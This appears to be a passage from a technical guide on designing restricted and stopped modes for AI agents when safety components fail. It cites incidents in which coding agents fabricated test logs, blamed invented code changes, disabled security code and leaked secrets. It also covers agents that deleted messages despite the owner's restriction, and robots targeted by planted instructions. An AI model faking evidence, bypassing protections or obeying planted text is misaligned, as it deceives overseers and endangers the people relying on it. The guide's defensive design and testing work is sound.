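Agents sometimes make false reports in ordinary use. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without support to have done or investigated something. In 53, an agent produced false evidence, such as a made-up test log. One agent caused a crash, then used an invented history of code changes to blame something else. Al Hasan and Biswas classify what the agents wrote and make no claim about the agents' intentions.

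If the agent reports an outage that never happened, the employee who approves uploads during outages may waive a scan that would have worked. The host program should therefore show the employee its own record of the scanner's replies alongside the agent's explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest automating this comparison, with an alert when an agent reports a timeout but the log shows a successful reply, though they haven't tested the idea.

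### Coding agents that worked around an obstacle

Some of the coding incidents resemble the case in which the office agent bypassed its scanner. One agent disabled security code to get past failing tests. Another ran into a connection error, searched a local file for a solution and sent production secrets to an outside service's logs. Both agents were working on legitimate tasks and treated a protection or boundary as another obstacle.

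Al Hasan and Biswas rate 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. Of the 547, 134 involved destructive actions, such as deleting files, and 100 involved bypassed access controls; some involved both. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. Errors are common in this work, which may give agents more occasions to improvise, but developers also often use coding agents for it. The study can't determine how much each factor contributes, and like other collections of user reports, it can't give a failure rate.

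Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding agents have defined ways to halt safely when they can't finish a task. A missing file can be as good a reason to halt as a failed scanner. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 22 November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. Because environment variables often hold credentials, a search for one missing setting can turn up many unrelated secrets.

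The account is based on AI Scout, a product of the security vendor NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in such stories. The headline also relies on the agent's admission. An agent can make up a description of its actions as easily as it can make up an error message, so a log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

The incident is still a plausible example of an agent choosing its own fallback. Under the office agent's start-up rules, the host program must stop if it can't read a configuration file, but the rules don't cover a file that the model looks for later, during a task. The host program can limit the damage by starting the agent's shell with only the environment variables that the current task needs, so that the agent could search all of them and find no password for anything else.

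## How should a restricted mode work?

An agent that improvises when something breaks may choose a dangerous fallback, as the coding assistant did when it searched the computer's environment variables. The company can prevent much of this by deciding in advance what the office agent may still do while a protection is missing, and having the host program enforce that decision.

### Three states for the office agent

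In the normal state, the agent can do everything its owner has allowed, and every check is active. In the restricted state, it can't take actions that depend on the missing protection, but it can still take others. In the stopped state, it can't use any tools, but the host program keeps running so that it can save drafts and report what happened.

| What is missing | State | Read and search | Edit drafts | Upload |
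| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner | Restricted | Yes | Yes | Only files with an unexpired "clean" result or an employee's approval |
| Policy engine | Restricted for an hour, then stopped | Folders that the saved policy allows | No | No |
| Audit log | Restricted | Non-confidential files | No | No |
| Identity service | Stopped | No | No | No |
| Human approver | Restricted | Yes | Yes | Scanned files, to partners already approved |

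The policy engine decides whether each action complies with the company's rules. If the engine fails, the host program can use a saved copy of the rules for a while, but an old copy may contain a permission that the company has withdrawn. If the audit log fails, nobody can reconstruct what the agent changed or sent. Without the identity service, the host program can't tell the owner from a stranger, so even searching is unsafe.

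Several components may fail together. Let A be the set of actions the agent may normally take, and P₁, P₂ and so on the sets that the table allows for each missing component. Then

permitted = A ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ …

If the scanner and the approver are both missing, the agent can upload only files that already have a "clean" result, and only to approved partners. If the combined restrictions leave no permitted action, the agent stops.

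A block on uploads must also block every other way for data to leave the company, including email and requests to web addresses that contain confidential text. "Read and search" in the table therefore refers to the company's own files, not the web.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small project that authorizes agents' tool calls, contains a similar table. If its audit queue is full, AegisAgent refuses high-risk actions and anything that changes data, but still evaluates requests for low-risk reads. If it can't read its policy file at start-up, it doesn't start. If an administrator freezes an agent because of a suspected attack, the agent can't even read data.

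According to AegisAgent's guide, a test backs every row of its table, but the listed tests don't cover a full audit queue or an unreadable policy file. The rows for those two cases therefore describe intended behaviour more than demonstrated behaviour.

People also need to know which work the agent did in restricted mode. A summary written when the agent couldn't search some folders may look complete but omit something important. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, has the host software record each period of reduced operation so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. The office agent's host program could add a line to each draft naming the folders the agent couldn't search.

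### A scanner failure, minute by minute

Suppose the scanner sends a signal every 10 seconds, and the host program acts after 30 seconds without one, as in the watchdog example.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | The scanner crashes just after sending a signal. |
| 14:00:30 | The host program enters the restricted state, removes the upload tool from the model's list and withdraws the agent's upload credentials. |
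| 14:01 | The host program notifies the owner and tells the model that uploads are unavailable. |
| 14:05 | The agent finishes a report. The host program puts it in a queue. |
| 14:20 | The scanner restarts and sends signals again. The host program begins testing it but keeps the restriction. |
| 14:30 | The scanner has passed ten tests. The host program restores upload permission and starts working through the queue. |

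Uploads already need a "clean" reply, so the restriction is a second barrier. It also stops the agent from wasting time on uploads that can't succeed.

Stopping the agent's task is not enough to withdraw its credentials. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a token already issued to another service may stay valid after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the agent received a one-hour token at 13:45, the partner's server might accept it until 14:45. The host program should send that server a revocation request and also block the agent's own connection to it. If a file is still allowed to go out, the host program can upload it using a new single-use credential.

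If the scanner crashes during an upload, the host program can let the upload finish as long as the file has passed its scan and hasn't changed since. It should cut the connection if the fault casts doubt on the upload, for example if the identity service reports that someone has stolen the owner's account. The host program can upload every file under a temporary name and rename it once the upload is complete, so that the partner doesn't open half a report.

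The notice to the owner might read: "Uploads are paused because the scanner stopped replying at 14:00. You can still search and edit. One report is waiting. For urgent reports, call the duty manager." The host program should write this notice from its own records, since agents sometimes report faults that did not occur. OpenAI recommends that operators know which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

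The queue should store each report's fingerprint, destination, deadline and requester's name. It shouldn't store permission to send the report, because that permission may change while the report waits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at start-up. The host program should therefore scan each queued report and check its authorization again just before sending it. It should also release the reports gradually, since a rush could overload a scanner that has just recovered.

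### Why the model must not choose its own state

The model receives information about a fault only through text, which can be false or incomplete. An attacker might claim in a planted email that the scanner is working again. A restriction can also disappear when the host program replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes tests of agents whose summaries had lost the owner's restrictions. In one task, the owner had told the agent to list some messages and wait for confirmation before deleting any. The summary left this out, and the agent deleted three messages. In another task, two models given the same shortened summary behaved differently at the last step. But if the host program enforces the restriction, a bad summary can't remove it, whichever model the company uses.

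*Agentao* (2026), a design for a host program, treats the model as an unreliable but not malicious decision-maker and relies on the host program to enforce the limits. Ma and colleagues do the same in ARGUS, where a security requirement stays in force when a tool fails or the plan changes.

The model can safely pause its own task when something seems wrong. It shouldn't be able to put the whole agent into the restricted state, because an attacker could then use one planted message to stop everybody's work.

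### When to lift the restriction, and who may do it

Before lifting the restriction, the host program should test the restarted scanner with known samples, for example one harmless and one confidential file every minute for ten minutes, and restart the count after any wrong answer. If a faulty scanner passes each test with probability q, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability qⁿ:

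| Chance of passing one test (q) | Passes 1 test | Passes 5 in a row | Passes 10 in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Ten tests will almost always expose a scanner that fails half the time. But a scanner that fails one test in ten has about a one-in-three chance of passing all ten, so the regular tests have to continue afterwards. Spreading the tests over ten minutes also helps, because a scanner that slowly runs out of memory could pass ten tests in a second and crash soon after.

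This makes the restriction quick to impose and slow to lift. Otherwise, a scanner that keeps crashing and restarting would switch the agent in and out of restricted mode, and each return to normal would release more of the queue to a faulty scanner.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a host program with five levels of restriction. The program moves to a stricter level when it detects signs of an attack, and returns to a looser one after a period without further problems. On average, the system reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42% compared with an unprotected agent. These figures cover four defences working together, so they don't show how much the levels of restriction contributed. The tests also didn't cover outages.

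After an ordinary outage, the host program can lift the restriction automatically once the tests succeed. If the company suspects an attack, or the audit log has a gap, security staff should investigate first. A scanner that crashed because of a malicious file may pass every sample test and then crash again when it reaches that file.

The employee whose upload is blocked should be able to request an exception for that one report, but not lift the restriction. AegisAgent ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact action, so the approval doesn't cover an edited report. Each approval also works only once and expires after a set time.

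Lifting the restriction for everyone while the scanner is still down is a bigger step, and the company could require two people to approve it. *AuthGuard-R*, the authorization gate for robots, similarly requires more approvals as the risk rises. One operator can approve routine movement, a restricted area may also require a supervisor's approval, and switching off a safety interlock may require approval from several people in a designated group.

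### Half-finished work and deadlines

Suppose the agent updates a partner's price list by deleting the old file and then uploading a new one. If the scanner fails between the two steps, the partner has no price list. The agent can avoid this by uploading the new file before deleting the old one.

For tasks that can't be arranged this way, the host program should keep a record of completed steps, and the company should decide beforehand whether an interrupted task is safer to finish or to undo. The restricted state then has to permit whichever the company chose. For example, it could let the host program restore the partner's old price list from a saved copy, because the partner has already seen that file.

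SafeHarness also saves the agent's state regularly and restores an earlier one if it detects that planted instructions caused an action. This can repair the agent's own files but can't undo an upload.

When a task has a deadline, the host program has to alert an employee early enough for them to act before it. If a report is due at 17:00, and the employee may take an hour to respond and needs 30 minutes to read it, the host program has to alert the employee by 15:30. The employee can then weigh the harm from a delay against the risk of a leak.

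If nobody responds, the host program could send the partner a fixed message: "Today's report is delayed. Please call our office." The company approves the wording in advance and the model can't add to it, so the message can go out without a scan. It will prompt the partner to call, but it won't replace a warning about a contaminated batch.

### Emergency actions for a robot

A moving machine can't always wait for an approver, which is why AuthGuard-R authorizes a few emergency actions in advance.

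For ordinary work, the operator signs a digital description of the robot's mission. It specifies the robot, the objects it may handle, where it may go and when permission expires. Before each action, the gate checks the signature and compares the proposed action with the mission. A separate check tests whether the action is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both checks pass.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 and its camera reads a notice that all deliveries should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 may be safe, but the gate rejects it because text seen by a camera can't change a signed destination. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission.

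The paper's tests used planted instructions of this kind on two language models, with 120 trials each. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 23 unauthorized actions and Qwen2.5 7B proposed 86, and the gate rejected all 109. The gate gave the same protection with both models because its decision doesn't depend on how well the model resists an attack.

In a separate test, the gate accepted all seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to show that it rarely blocks useful work, since a gate that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven. AuthGuard-R's developers call their results preliminary and haven't yet connected the gate to a full robot simulator.

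The reported tests don't cover a crashed policy checker or the emergency actions, the two cases that matter most for a restricted mode. But one early mistake shows how an emergency action could go wrong. The robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the developers had left this condition out of the mission. Until they added it, the gate allowed the robot to return when it shouldn't have.

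Each emergency action needs a condition that limits when it can be triggered. If a robot returns to base whenever it sees a sign reading "emergency", anyone can end its mission by printing one. Stopping may need a looser condition than returning to base, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one, except when the robot is in the middle of a road.

### Training the safety check and the fallback together

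Stopping can be the wrong response for a car approaching an obstacle at speed. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a system called ReGuard to recognise danger early and take over with safer actions. ReGuard resembles the Simplex architecture, but it learns from simulation when to switch and what to do, instead of using a verified controller.

Let ℓ(s) measure how far the situation s is from failure. For the car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of the current situation is

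V = max over possible behaviours of (min over future times of ℓ(s))

The inner part finds the closest the car will come to failure under a given behaviour, and the outer part chooses the behaviour that keeps that distance as large as possible. If V is negative, the car can no longer avoid failure whatever it does. Leaving out chance, the score of a proposed action is

Q = the smaller of ℓ(s′) and V′

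where s′ is the situation after the action and V′ is its value. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard takes over and chooses the action with the highest Q. The same score tells it when to intervene and what to do.

The researchers trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate Q from a written description of the road. They then compared several systems in a driving simulator:

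| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same method, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fallback trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the general-purpose models, but it still failed in nearly one drive in five. It also tended to overestimate its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

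In a shopping simulation, the agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five before training. Eight carts are too few to say much about the difference.

Another driving test shows why the check and the fallback need to match. Pandya and colleagues paired ReGuard's fallback with its own check, and a different fallback with a check that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The second fallback had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives when it drove the whole way, but it barely improved the results when it took over only after the check predicted a crash. By then, the car often could not avoid crashing.

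The office agent has the same problem if its host program warns an employee five minutes before a deadline. The warning may work and the employee may be competent, but the employee has no time to read the report. The company should measure how long the review takes and time the warning accordingly.

ReGuard learns one fixed definition of failure and needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. A company is unlikely to have such a simulator for office work, where fixed rules and a queue are easier to test.

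### Three objections to a restricted mode

AWS's argument against rarely used fallbacks seems to apply to a restricted mode too, since its code might not run for months. The company can run that code regularly by starting the agent in restricted mode every time and having the host program switch it to normal mode only after all five protections pass their tests. A mistake that blocks searching or wrongly allows uploads would then show up in ordinary use rather than during an emergency.

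The restricted mode gives the agent the same tools with fewer permissions, so the company doesn't have to maintain a second way of sending reports. But starting the agent doesn't test how it handles an interrupted upload or a long queue, so those need fault drills.

False alarms also disrupt work. Suppose the network loses 1% of the scanner's signals. At one signal every 10 seconds, the host program misses about 86 a day. If it restricted the agent after a single missed signal, employees would soon want to disable the feature. If it waited for three missed signals in a row, and losses were independent, it would restrict the agent by mistake only about three times a year. At ten minutes of testing each time, new uploads would be blocked for about half an hour a year. Real network faults often come in bursts, so the company should base the limit on its own records.

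An attacker who crashes the scanner can still delay uploads, but this is less disruptive than stopping the whole agent because employees can keep searching and writing.

Employees may also work around the restriction. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. An employee who can't upload a report through the office agent might paste it into a personal chatbot, where the company can't scan or log it. Quick exceptions for urgent reports make this less tempting. If exceptions are frequent, the company should treat that as a sign that the scanner is unreliable or the rule is too strict.

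Advice alone protects less than an enforced limit. Pandya and colleagues tested a version of ReGuard that could only advise a driver simulated by a second language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64% for an ordinary driver, but only from 26% to 42% for a driver told to ignore advice unless it seemed urgent. Simulated drivers may not behave like people, but the company still shouldn't rely on a warning that employees can ignore if the host program could block the upload instead.

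### Fault drills

In a fault drill, the company breaks a component on purpose and observes the result. It should use harmless files marked as confidential and a test server in place of the partner's, so that a failed drill doesn't cause a real leak. Stopping the scanner is the easiest fault to create, but the drills should also include:

- A scanner that replies too late, or with text the host program can't read.
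- A scanner that calls every file clean.
- A scanner that recovers for a minute and then fails again.
- A failure in the middle of an upload.
- An outage of the scanner while the human approver is away.

OpenAI recommends holding response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The company should repeat the drills after it changes the model, adds a tool or updates the host program, because any of these changes could create a new way to bypass the scanner.

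| What to record | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Time from the fault to the restriction | Slow or missing detection |
| Every file that reached the test server | Uploads that bypassed the scanner |
| Result of trying the withdrawn credential | A token that still works |
| What the agent tried after the refusal | A route the company forgot to block |
| Time until the approver responded | A warning that comes too late |
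| Reports lost, duplicated or sent without a new scan | Faults in the queue |
| Time and test results before the return to normal | A restriction lifted too early |
| Exceptions requested and granted | Rules that employees can't work with |

The agent's attempts are worth recording even if the host program blocked them all. If the agent tried to email the report after losing the upload tool, only the block on email prevented a leak, so the company should check that block especially carefully.

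Five components that can each work or fail give 32 combinations, not counting slow replies and wrong answers. The company can test each single failure and the most likely pairs, then add any combination that has caused trouble. Drills are better at finding mistakes than at proving that leaks are rare. Even if the drills resemble real faults, twenty without a leak show only, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 14% of such faults would cause one.

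### Official guidance and European law

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). By this standard, the company should start the office agent on harmless internal work and allow partner uploads only after its drills succeed.

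The agencies also describe how a partial failure can spread when several agents work together. One agent invents an answer because a tool has failed, and the next agent accepts it as true. If the office agent passes work to other agents, the host program should send its current state with the work so that the other agents' host programs can apply the same restriction.

OpenAI's guide recommends responding to an incident by stopping the unsafe work, removing only the specific capability that poses the risk, repairing the damage and then improving the rules or tests. It advises companies to automate only well-defined responses that they have approved in advance. Withdrawing upload permission when the scanner fails could be automated this way, but a person must decide whether an unexplained crash was an attack.

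Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It doesn't prescribe particular fallback states, tests or time limits, so providers have to choose them and justify their choices.

The EU has postponed these requirements. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An agent that only searches files and sends reports would probably not count as high-risk. If the company also used it to assess people's creditworthiness, it generally would, and the 2027 date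 would apply.
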